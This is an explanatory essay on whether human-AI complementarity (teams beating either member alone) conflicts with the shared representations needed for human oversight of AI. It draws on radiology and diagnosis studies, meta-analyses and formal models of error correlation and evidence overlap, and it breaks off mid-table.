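# Whether human-AI complementarity conflicts with shared representations

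## What do complementarity and shared representations mean, and why might they conflict?

Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system perform better together than either does alone. Researchers in medicine, economics and computer science look for it wherever experts make decisions with an AI's help, because without it the better of the two would do at least as well alone. Other researchers, who study human control of AI, argue that people can supervise a system only if they and the system share some of their representations of the task, each other and the goal. These two aims may conflict, because a team gains when its members make different mistakes, and members who represent a task in the same way might well make the same ones.

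### Two kinds of reader, one scan

In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, for example, Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists and two commercial AI systems search the same 102 chest CT scans for lung nodules and larger masses. Two other radiologists compiled the reference list of 353 nodules and masses. The participating radiologists found more of these than the AI systems did (90.4% and 94.3%, compared with 89.2% and 80.2%) and raised fewer false alarms per scan (1.61 and 3.56, compared with 5.28 and 7.97).

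But the radiologists and the AI systems missed different lesions. In one patient, both AI systems marked a faint, hazy spot (a ground-glass nodule) that both radiologists had missed. In another, both radiologists found a large mass that neither AI system marked. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that the training data explain the AI systems' miss, because screening scans mostly show small, solitary nodules. In a mammography study, AI and people also missed different cancers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 breast cancers on which an AI and at least one human reader had disagreed. The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that people missed. The sample was small and hand-picked, but it is odd that people tended to miss the larger tumours.

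Watanabe and colleagues did not test whether a radiologist and the software together would have done better on the lung scans, but their figures set limits on how well a pair could do. For the radiologist who found 90.4% of the nodules and the AI system that found 89.2%, the pair would find 90.4% if the software found only nodules that the radiologist had also found, and all of them if their misses never coincided. Where a real pair falls between these limits depends on error correlation, the degree to which two judges tend to be wrong on the same cases. Both limits assume an oracle, an imagined perfect router that picks the right answer whenever either source has it. Actual routing means collecting a human answer and an AI answer for each case and choosing between them without knowing which is right, which is not trivial with five or more false alarms per scan.

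Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state the definition formally. Let L stand for loss, a measure of error over a set of cases whose right answers are known. A team achieves complementarity on those cases when

L(team) < min{ L(person), L(AI) }.

Nobody can compute the quantity until the correct answer is known, so it can't guide the diagnosis of a current patient. Two poor judges can qualify if they do slightly better together than either does alone. The formula also leaves out fairness and the time the collaboration takes. Ferrario and colleagues add that the team's answer may differ from both members' initial answers, since two numerical estimates can be averaged and discussion can produce a third diagnosis. Routing is therefore only one way to get a gain.

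A representation is the way a person or an AI encodes a task, that is, which features, categories and relations they distinguish. Two readers can represent the same image differently. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2020) showed this by blurring mammograms. Ten radiologists and five neural networks judged 720 breast exams at nine levels of blur. For soft tissue lesions, blurring made the networks' judgements worse but did not affect the radiologists', so the networks had been relying on fine detail that radiologists ignore. Makino and colleagues consider that detail spurious. For microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium), blurring made both groups' judgements worse. Even there, some of the detail the networks used lay outside the regions that radiologists had marked as suspicious, and the researchers could not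 tell whether it was noise or an undiscovered sign of disease.

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems judge the same things to be similar or different. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) showed radiologists a reference chest X-ray and two others, and asked which of the two was clinically more like the reference. Two radiologists made the same choice in 73 of 100 trials. Over 300 trials, 18 public AI models matched one radiologist's choices between 43% and 51% of the time, and none beat chance. Many of those trials had no clear answer, but the models did no better on the 77 where only one candidate shared a finding with the reference. The comparison is limited to two radiologists from one department.

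A mental model is a representation that someone uses to explain and predict a task, a system or a partner. For example, the AI systems in the lung study sometimes marked forks in blood vessels as nodules. A radiologist who knows this, and knows that the software can also overlook a large mass, has a useful mental model of the software without knowing anything about the features inside the network.

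With that knowledge the radiologist can delete the false marks and add the missing ones. This is oversight, which means checking an AI's outputs or actions to find and correct its errors. Assistance means showing a person the AI's answers, reasons or evidence before the person judges. The same screen is often used for both. The interface is everything that passes between the person and the AI (marks, probabilities, warnings, commands).

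### Meaningful human control

The demand for shared representations comes from philosophy and from a debate about autonomous weapons. People worried about these weapons had proposed keeping a human somewhere in the chain of decision. It soon became clear that a human's presence guarantees little when a system works faster than anyone can follow (Kozlovski, 2025, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*). Human control therefore had to be "meaningful", and that term needed a definition.

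In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered two necessary conditions for such control. They adapted the conditions from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own.

The first condition, tracking, requires that the system respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. A system can get good results without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, Makino and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier, approved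 for use in Europe, that had learned to associate surgical skin markings with melanoma. Its false positive rate rose by 40% in an outside test.

The relevant reasons may belong to a designer or legislator instead of the operator, and they may be bad. For example, a weapon that carries out a commander's unlawful attack satisfies tracking. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that agentic systems, which carry out long tasks on their own, can respond perfectly to the reasons closest to the task and still fail to respond to more distant ones.

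The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must both understand its capabilities and possible effects and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails because nobody meets both requirements. The same would happen in radiology if a software vendor knew its system's limits but assumed the hospital would answer for its use, while the hospital accepted responsibility but overestimated the system.

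Kozlovski points out that the framework, by design, leaves open how much that one person must understand. Knowing how the system typically behaves might be enough, or tracing might require expert knowledge of its inner logic. The radiologist who knows about vessel forks and large masses could meet the first standard, but almost no clinician would meet the second.

Neither condition mentions representations, but Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) derive from them a need for "appropriate and mutually compatible representations" in *Meaningful human control*, a well-known design proposal. The term "shared representations" covers both identical representations and compatible ones, which can differ but support the same expectations about what the person and the AI must coordinate on. For example, lung software may encode a nodule in terms that no radiologist would recognise. The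 software and the radiologist still have compatible representations of the division of labour if the software's design assumes that someone will check every mark it makes, and the radiologist takes checking to be part of the job.

### Four things that can be shared

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "shared", which can refer to the evidence, the way of representing the task, the answers, or knowledge of each other's roles, limits and goals. The radiology studies show that a human and an AI can share some of these without sharing the others.

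The radiologists and AI systems in Watanabe's study shared little except the evidence. Both examined the same images, and the radiologists had no clinical information and could not see each other's marks. The radiologists and the AI systems marked the images differently. In ordinary practice, even the evidence differs, because the radiologist has usually also read the referral and the laboratory results.

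In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether extra evidence and an AI's answers improve radiologists' diagnoses. Their 227 radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, with the AI's probability for each disease, with the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had, or with both. The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, measured against the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI's probabilities did not improve them on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

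When an AI shows a radiologist only a probability, the radiologist receives its answer but not its representation, and can't see which features of the image produced that answer. Because the radiologist and the AI both draw on the same X-ray, the radiologist already has some of the AI's information, and this share is called the overlap. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists combined the AI's information with their own as though the two were statistically independent.

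Two readers can share a representation and still answer differently. In a study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, two radiologists, who had presumably learned much the same categories, judged whether a named finding was present in 150 X-rays and gave the same answer on 111. Some AI models in the study showed the reverse, giving similar answers despite having different representations. These models were trained on the same chest X-rays and diagnostic labels, differed only in random seed, and were among the most accurate in the study. Yet when two of them each picked out the X-rays most similar to a given one, no more than a tenth of their picks coincided.

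Knowledge of roles and limits is different again, because it can exist before there is a patient. According to the manufacturers' inserts, one of the two lung systems reports solid nodules from 3 mm and ground-glass nodules from 5 mm, while the other reports all nodules from 2 mm. A radiologist who has read the inserts knows these limits without having seen a scan, an answer or an internal feature. A colleague who hasn't read them may see the scan and all the first system's marks and still assume that it examined and dismissed an unmarked 4 mm ground-glass nodule.

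### The argument for a conflict

Some designers already treat the tension as real. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Hasan Amin and colleagues (2026) contrast an aligned AI, which fosters people's trust, with a complementary AI, which raises the team's performance, and build a system that switches between the two. The claim that oversight itself makes the team lose its advantage is stronger and depends on four premises.

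1. A human-AI team outperforms its members because they make different errors.
2. They make different errors because they represent the task differently.
3. Sharing representations removes that difference.
4. Oversight needs shared representations.

Therefore, oversight costs complementarity.

The conclusion follows only if "shared representations" means the same thing in premises 3 and 4. If premise 3 holds only for identical representations of the task, and premise 4 only for compatible knowledge of roles and limits, both could be true without implying a conflict. So we need evidence on whether each premise is true, and for which kind of sharing.

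The useful experiments for premise 1 score the person, the AI and the team on the same cases. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which reports studies with 1,626 users on three tasks, describes the ideal team as one whose members' mistakes overlap as little as possible. If that is right, teams should gain less as their members' errors become more correlated. The premise would be doubtful if teams whose members make similar errors gained just as much, perhaps because discussion led them to answers that neither had at the start. A team whose members made different errors but gained nothing would not refute the premise, because different errors may be necessary but not sufficient, since someone still has to recognise which answer is right.

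Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, hold that people and machine-learning systems work with different models of the world, as Premise 2 requires. But *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), summarising that taxonomy, also lists differences in information, objectives and output capabilities as sources of complementarity. Any of these could lead two judges who represent the task alike to make different errors, so they need to be ruled out as explanations. The natural test is to give both judges the same evidence and see whether their errors still differ. They did in the lung study, but that does not quite isolate representation, because software set to ignore solid nodules under 3 mm will pass over a 2 mm one however it represents the lung.

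To test premise 3, researchers would have to move an AI's representation towards people's, or people's towards the AI's, hold accuracy steady and check whether the two begin to fail on the same cases. Results from the X-ray models suggest one reason why the outcome is hard to predict. Public models had few similarity judgements in common, yet a linear mapping between two models' encodings, fitted on 4,096 unlabelled X-rays, let a classifier built on one model work on the other with 98.7% of its original performance. The mapping made the two representations usable together while leaving them different. This result doesn't show whether anything similar would work between a model and a person.

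Premise 4 depends on how much understanding oversight requires. Experiments can compare how many errors overseers catch when they represent the task as the AI does and when they don't. They can also separately vary what people know about the AI's limits. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of research on teams of people and AI agents, concludes that shared mental models are essential for complementarity, but that complete overlap in how members understand the team's workings and abilities is neither achievable nor necessary. If the review is right, a team whose members knew nothing of each other's abilities would struggle to achieve complementarity, whether or not anyone was overseeing the AI.

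## Do human-AI teams do better because their members err differently?

In experiments, human-AI teams have on average done worse than their better member alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and scored the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To put accuracies, errors and quality ratings on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, teams beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever member was better.

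The average covers very different results. Where the person was the better judge, teams beat both members (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, teams did clearly worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One group of experimenters got both outcomes with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Part of the difference may also arise because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. People who mostly keep their own answers end up near their own score, which puts the team below its better member only if the AI's score is higher.

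There were signs that teams might be improving. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that teams' shortfall against their better member disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But the shortfall has returned with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used a pipeline in which AI agents find, screen and code new experiments as they appear. By October 2026 it held 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 and fell 0.35 short of the better member. The second figure rests on just 171 results because the other experiments never measured the AI alone, so most of this literature can't be used to judge whether teams achieve complementarity. Humans also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the pipeline. In medicine, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Human–large language model collaboration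 in clinical medicine*, that clinicians working with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone.

None of these averages tests premise 1, because nobody recorded whether the members had erred on the same cases. A team may disappoint because its members make the same mistakes, or because they make different ones and the person then picks the wrong answer. Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that teams did somewhat better when participants learned the right answer afterwards. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants got this feedback and with losses when they didn't. Feedback can teach people where the AI errs without changing those errors. But the comparison is between studies, and those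 with feedback may differ in other ways.

Teams can also gain by giving each member the part of the work it does better. This has little to do with premise 1, which is about teams where both members answer the same question. In the 2024 data, teams lost ground on tasks where they chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) but not on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19, from 34 results and not distinguishable from zero). Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine filling-in to the AI. In the 2026 data, teams also did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts of the work, though that analysis was exploratory.

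### Combining answers that were given separately

Researchers can measure how much a human-AI team gains from its members' different errors by collecting each member's answers separately and combining them with a formula, so that people's judgement about the AI doesn't affect the result. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform for doctors, where physicians had submitted 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses. The researchers gave the same case descriptions to five language models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B) and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses.

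A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a source's list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. Each source's points were multiplied by a weight that reflected its accuracy on a separate set of cases, and the diagnosis with the most points won. Before scoring, software matched synonyms and misspellings to a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as one diagnosis.

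One physician combined with one model did better than either alone. Four of the five models outperformed the average physician, but adding a single physician improved all of them. The weakest model was worse than the average physician but still generally helped physicians a little.

Zöller and colleagues attribute this to the members making different errors, and their data support this. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those. Physicians missed it in 49% of all cases, and the models named it in 31% to 51% of those. These figures imply that the most accurate model and a physician both missed about 24% of cases. If their misses had been independent, this share would have been about 17% (0.34 × 0.49), and if the physician had missed every case the model missed, it would have been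 34%. Their errors are therefore positively correlated, presumably because some cases are hard for everyone, but the overlap is far from complete. An oracle that always chose the better of the two lists would have raised the share of cases with the correct diagnosis from 66% for the model alone to about 76%.

It also matters which wrong answer each member gives. There are tens of thousands of possible disorders, and when a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom put the same wrong diagnosis first. The points for wrong answers were therefore spread across different diagnoses, while correct diagnoses received points from several sources. The models agreed with one another much more, especially when they were wrong.

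These gains are probably larger than they would be in a hospital. An editorial board picked the cases partly for their teaching value, which may have left out the most ordinary ones. The models are several generations old, and adding a physician helped the best model least. Doctors also didn't have to read a model's answer and decide what to do with it.

That last step can lose much of the advantage. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared two procedures on ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions about skin lesions, colonoscopies, deepfakes, news headlines and other material. In the usual procedure, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. The alternative was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45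 percentage points overall.

It also uses more labour, since between 22% and 49% of cases needed the second person. But advice worked less well because people too often rejected the AI's correct answers. When the AI contradicted them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person reached that answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own correct answer in 80% of disagreements, whereas the second person sided against the AI in only 47%. Because the AI was right in 77% of all cases, advised people lost more than they gained by keeping their own answers.

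The 47% comes from cases that the first person got right and the AI got wrong. A second, independent person still made the AI's mistake in about half of them. As in the diagnosis study, then, people and AI erred together more often than chance would suggest. Berger and colleagues also report that their procedure did not always outperform the AI. Where advised people had done worse than the AI alone, it narrowed the gap.

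### How correlated errors limit a pair

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much a given degree of error correlation reduces a team's performance on classification tasks. In its model, a judge who looks at a picture forms a hidden score for every possible label. The judge's strength is how much higher the correct label tends to score than the rest. Noise pushes the scores up or down, and the latent correlation, ρ, is the degree to which it pushes a person's and a machine's scores in the same direction. If ρ is high, a picture that makes "bear" look too likely to the person will usually do the same to the machine. If ρ is zero, knowing the person's mistake doesn't help predict the machine's. The correlation is latent because nobody can observe a person's scores, so the model infers them from the person's chosen label and confidence.

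Let h be the person's strength, m the machine's and σ the amount of noise. If someone combines the two sets of scores in the best possible way, the pair has the strength

r = (1/σ) × √[ (h² + m² − 2hmρ) / (1 − ρ²) ].

The higher r is, the more often the correct label comes out on top. Now set σ to 1 and let both members have a strength of 1. The formula shrinks to

r = √[ 2 / (1 + ρ) ],

which gives 1.20 at a correlation of 0.4 and 1.08 at 0.7. At a correlation of 1 the pair has a strength of 1, no better than either member alone. With only two labels to choose from, these strengths correspond to accuracies of about 80%, 78% and 76%. For equally strong members, premise 1 is therefore right: the less correlated their errors, the more they gain.

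To measure the correlations, Steyvers and colleagues distorted each of 1,200 photographs at four levels of noise, producing 4,800 images. They asked 145 people to sort 200 images each into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified all the images. The researchers retrained the networks on noisy images to different degrees, so that some performed worse than people and some better.

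The latent correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two networks. Some images fooled nearly all the networks and none of the people, and others did the reverse. A person paired with a network often beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, even when one member was somewhat weaker.

Steyvers and colleagues call that comparison with other pairs complementarity, and it is a stricter test than beating each member alone. In 320 comparisons, mixed pairs passed it only within a narrow range where the person and the network were about equally accurate. If a machine is far better than any person, a second machine of the same quality will help it more than a person would, even though the two machines share more of their errors.

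Steyvers and colleagues drew the band for correlations of 0.33 between person and machine, 0.62 between people and 0.71 between machines. Under the formula, these values mean that the machine has to be between 0.79 and 1.39 times as strong as the person. If the person gets 76% of two-label cases right, the machine has to get between 71% and 84% right. If their errors were completely uncorrelated, the band would widen, but only to between 63% and 96%.

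This discussion of premise 1 needs the looser test, and under that test the band disappears. A pair that combines its scores optimally never does worse than its stronger member, since it can always ignore the weaker one. Correlated errors can reduce the gain to zero, but they can't by themselves cause a loss. So when Vaccaro and colleagues find that teams do worse than their better member, the loss must come from how the two were combined, regardless of how correlated their errors were.

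The information used to combine the members' answers makes a large difference to accuracy. On the noisiest images, mixed pairs reached 63.6% accuracy when Steyvers and colleagues combined only the labels, and 74.8% when they also used both members' confidence and a record of which categories each tended to mix up. The members and their errors were identical in both calculations. The machine's confidence contributed most, possibly because it covered all 16 labels, while the person's covered only the chosen one.

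Steyvers and colleagues argue that good advice should be as independent of human judgement as possible, and they note that this goes against the aim of building models that process information as people do.

### When more correlation helps

Less correlation is not always better. Suppose the person has a strength of 1 and the machine a strength of 3, with σ still 1.

| Latent correlation | Pair with strengths 1 and 1 | Pair with strengths 1 and 3 |
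|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| 0.33 | 1.23 | 3.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.20 | 3.01 |
| 0.7 | 1.08 | 3.37 |

As the correlation rises, the unequal pair first gets weaker and then stronger. It is weakest when the correlation equals the weaker member's strength divided by the stronger member's, which is one third here. At that point the person contributes nothing, so the pair is only as strong as the machine. At a correlation of 0.7, the pair is clearly stronger than the machine.

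A weak judge who shares the machine's errors can be more useful than one who doesn't, because the person's score contains little information about the correct label but a good deal about the noise that also distorts the machine's score. Someone who knows this can use the person's score to estimate the noise and subtract it, much as noise-cancelling headphones use a microphone to pick up and cancel the sound of an aeroplane. At a correlation of 0.7, the best weights are in the ratio of 2.3 for the machine to −1.1 for the person. The negative weight means that, for a given machine score, the more confident the person is in a label, the lower the combined confidence in that label should be.

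No clinic works like that, and I doubt a radiologist would agree to it. The method also requires knowing both members' strengths and the correlation precisely. If these are wrong, subtracting the person's score could make the team's results much worse. I don't expect the exception to help many actual teams, but it shows that premise 1 is not a mathematical law. Whether a difference in errors helps depends on how strong the members are and on what is known about them when their scores are combined.

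### When nobody knows how good the AI is

The formula assumes that the members' strengths are known. Someone who consults a new model, or an old model on a new kind of question, doesn't know them. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a forecaster in this position. She knows how good her own forecasts are, and she can quickly find out how the AI's forecasts compare with hers by asking it many questions. But she has no record of how closely the AI's forecasts match actual outcomes. A scientist, for instance, can get a thousand predictions from a language model in an afternoon but may need years to run the experiments.

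Byun and Wilder ask when a forecaster can be sure that using an AI will serve her better than ignoring it, at every level of AI quality she considers possible. It is enough that the AI's forecasts rise and fall with the truth to at least some minimum degree and that its errors are not positively correlated with hers. She can then remove from the AI's forecast whatever her own already predicts, and move her forecast a cautious fraction of the way towards what is left.

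If the errors are positively correlated, she can be sure of a gain only when

γ < δ × (error variance in her forecasts / total variance in her forecasts).

Here γ is the largest covariance she considers possible between her errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest between the AI's forecasts and the truth. If δ is 0.8 and half the variance in her forecasts is error, she can tolerate a γ of just under 0.4. If only a tenth is error, the limit is 0.08. Good forecasters, the people one would most like to help, can therefore tolerate little shared error. Without the uncertainty, this problem would disappear, because anything the AI added to what she already knows would be useful.

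Byun and Wilder next checked which situation real forecasters are in, using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.963. On predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.216. Some of the correlation on ForecastBench may come from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The cautious rule gained nothing on ForecastBench, but on the social science experiments it reduced the mean squared error of the best human-only forecast by about 3%, from 0.00524 to 0.00510.

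They also tried to change the correlation by changing the prompt, for example by telling the model to reason against the obvious answer or to look for factors that others might miss. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, falling to −0.338 with the contrarian prompt on the social science experiments. That prompt made the model's own forecasts worse than any other prompt did, raising their error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but it produced the best combined forecast (0.00490). The prompt that made the model most accurate produced hardly any gain. The improvements are small, but they are direct evidence for premise 1, because a less accurate model made the team more accurate by making different errors.

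### Differences that correct and differences that don't

Being wrong in a different way is still not enough when the team averages numbers. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* gives the exact condition for an average of two sets of estimates, with squared error as the measure of loss. Draw the AI's error as an arrow from the true values to its estimates, and the disagreement as an arrow from the AI's estimates to the person's. An average can beat both members only if the disagreement points at least partly back against the AI's error, and only if it goes far enough. If θ is the angle between the two arrows, the condition is

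cos θ < 0 and (length of disagreement / length of AI's error) > −cos θ.

Suppose an AI values each of two houses £10,000 too high, while an appraiser values the first £20,000 too low and the second £10,000 too high. The appraiser is less accurate than the AI, but if the team gives the appraiser a third of the weight, its estimate is exactly right for the first house and no worse than the AI's for the second. The team's squared error is half the AI's.

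Another appraiser values the first house £20,000 too high and the second one correctly. These errors also differ from the AI's, and the appraiser is better on the second house. But the appraiser's disagreement with the AI is at right angles to the AI's error, so no average of the two beats the AI alone. A third appraiser, who values both houses £8,000 too high, disagrees with the AI in the right direction but not by enough, so it is best to use that appraiser's figures alone.

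The second appraiser would still be useful to a team that could choose which estimate to use for each house. This kind of routing helps when one member is right where the other is wrong, but by definition it can never beat the oracle. Averaging helps when one estimate is too high and the other too low, and it can then beat even the oracle, as the first team does. But the same paper proves that in yes-or-no classification, averaging the two members' probabilities can't beat the oracle under the usual measures of loss. Complementarity is still possible there, because it only requires beating the better member overall, but a team choosing between two diagnoses can gain only on cases where exactly one member is right. The paper's house-price example uses real prices but invented human estimates, so how often real people disagree with an AI in a way that corrects its errors remains to be measured.

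### Is beating both members the right test?

All of this assumes that a good team is one that beats both of its members. Ferrario and colleagues argue that this is a poor standard when used alone. A team that prevents one error in ten thousand by doubling every doctor's reading time would pass, and so would a team that halves the error rate without adding any time. A team could also pass by improving overall while doing worse for one group of patients. If an AI made no errors on a set of cases, no team could beat it, so even a team that sensibly accepted every answer would fail.

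They reply by keeping the measure but claiming less for it. A patient who receives a diagnosis from a doctor and an AI can't check it, but can reasonably ask whether the process behind it is reliable. A record of the team outperforming both the doctor and the AI working alone is evidence that it is, particularly if the gain was large, took few resources to achieve and remained stable when the software changed. Other evidence is needed too, such as tests under the conditions of actual use, results for separate groups of patients and clear responsibility for errors. On this view, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable team.

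Vaccaro and colleagues defend the standard on practical grounds, since one could just use the better member alone if the team did not outperform it. But they accept that comparing the team with the person alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different questions. The strict test is right for premise 1, since a team that beats only the person may have improved only by copying a better AI. But the test is too narrow for a hospital deciding whether to keep a radiologist in the process, because even an AI that has made no errors so far may make one on the next scan, and a past score can't show whether anyone would catch it.

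## When does an AI's advice add to what a person already knows?

An AI's advice adds something only if it rests on evidence the person lacks. The person also has to use it well, because someone who mistakes familiar evidence for new evidence may do worse than with no advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Saurabh Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models both points mathematically. The model covers shared evidence, only one of the things a person and an AI can have in common, but it gives the clearest account of how sharing can remove a team's advantage.

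### The value of a signal

A signal is anything that carries information about the truth, such as a doctor's impression of a patient or an AI's probability. Its value, v, is the most that it could reduce expected loss for someone who used it perfectly:

v(signal) = lowest expected loss without the signal − lowest expected loss with it.

The marginal value of the AI's signal is what it adds for someone who already has their own:

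v(AI | person) = v(both signals) − v(person's signal).

Benchmarks measure an AI's value on its own, which can differ greatly from its marginal value, or how much it adds to what its users can already do. A hospital that buys software for its radiologists is paying for the marginal value. An AI that reads X-rays much as an expert does helps a novice a lot and the expert hardly at all. A new version may even score higher on the benchmark by getting better at spotting what the expert could already see.

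An AI's advice can also be worth much more when added to what a person already knows than it is alone. Saurabh Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. Among a million patients, each would flag 700 of the 1,000 sick people and 9,990 healthy ones, so a patient flagged by one of them has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If treatment requires more confidence than that, neither the doctor nor the AI is useful alone. But if their errors are independent, both will flag 490 sick people and only about 100 healthy ones, so a patient flagged by both has an 83.1% chance of having the disease.

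This result depends on the doctor's and the AI's judgments being independent. If both reacted to the same shadow on the X-ray, and so always flagged the same patients, the second flag would add nothing and the chance of disease would still be 6.5%. A doctor who didn't realise this would treat many healthy people.

### How overlap reduces what the AI can add

To measure this dependence, the model breaks evidence into small pieces called cues. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each estimating how severe a patient's illness is. Each cue is a noisy indication of the severity, and the doctor and the AI each average the cues they have. Loss is the squared error of the estimate. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the doctor also has. When the doctor and the AI are equally accurate, λ equals the correlation between their errors.

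The precision of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error, so more cues mean higher precision. Let p be the precision of what anyone would know before seeing the patient (how severe such illnesses usually are), h the precision of the doctor's evidence and a that of the AI's. The part of the AI's evidence that is new to the doctor then has the precision

n = (1 − λ)² / (1/a − λ²/h).

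A doctor working alone has an expected loss of 1/(p + h). If the doctor uses the AI's advice perfectly, the expected loss falls to 1/(p + h + n). The AI's precision, a, affects this loss only through n.

Few people use advice perfectly. For squared error and some other common measures of loss, Saurabh Amin and colleagues prove that

loss alone − loss with advice = v(AI | person) − cost of misuse,

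where the cost of misuse is the average distance, in the same measure of loss, between the person's decision and the best decision that the two signals allow. Advice does harm when the cost of misuse exceeds the marginal value.

The misuse they examine is correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. The doctor in the model knows how precise both signals are but doesn't realise that they overlap, and therefore counts the shared cues twice. The expected loss becomes

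1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a.

If p = 1 and the doctor and the AI each have a precision of 4, either one alone has a loss of 0.200.

| Overlap | Precision of the new information | Loss with optimal use | Loss with correlation neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.192 | 0.200 |

At an overlap of 0.9, the AI still has information that the doctor lacks, but correlation neglect exactly cancels the benefit. Suppose the average patient has a severity of 0, and the doctor's evidence and the AI's both point to 1. The doctor alone would estimate 0.80, because single readings tend to exaggerate and a sensible estimate stays closer to the average. The AI's agreement adds almost no confirmation, so the best estimate with its advice is 0.81. A doctor who treats that agreement as independent confirmation would estimate 0.89.

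Most of the loss in the table comes from the overlap itself, though. At an overlap of 0.5, even a perfect reasoner gains less than half as much from the AI as at zero (0.042 instead of 0.089), while misuse lowers the gain by only another 0.003. In this sense the suspicion behind the debate is right, since a person and an AI who share more evidence have less to offer each other.

But the last two columns differ only in whether the doctor knows about the overlap. Having the same evidence as the AI lowers the team's gain, but someone who knows which evidence the AI has used has a better mental model of it and gets more from its advice. An overseer would want to know what evidence the AI has, and that kind of sharing doesn't require having the same evidence.

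### Impairment, complementarity and automation

For someone who neglects correlation, the model has three regimes. In impairment, the person does best without the AI. In complementarity, the person and the AI do best together. In automation, the AI does best without the person. The regime depends on how good the AI is and how much its information overlaps with the person's.

If no more than half of the AI's evidence is familiar, its advice always helps the person, however weak the AI. Above one half, a weak AI does harm, and advice begins to help only once

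a > (p + h)(2λ − 1).

The AI alone beats the advised person once

a > [ h − 2λp + √( (h − 2λp)² + 8λh(p + h) ) ] / 4λ.

Complementarity needs an AI between these two thresholds. As overlap rises, the lower one goes up and the upper one comes down, until they meet at

λ = 1/2 + h / (2(p + h)).

For the doctor with a precision of 4, they meet at 0.9, which is why the gain in the worked example vanishes exactly there.

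| Overlap | Advice harms the doctor if the AI's precision is below | AI alone is best if its precision is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (never) | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | (never) | 6.2 |
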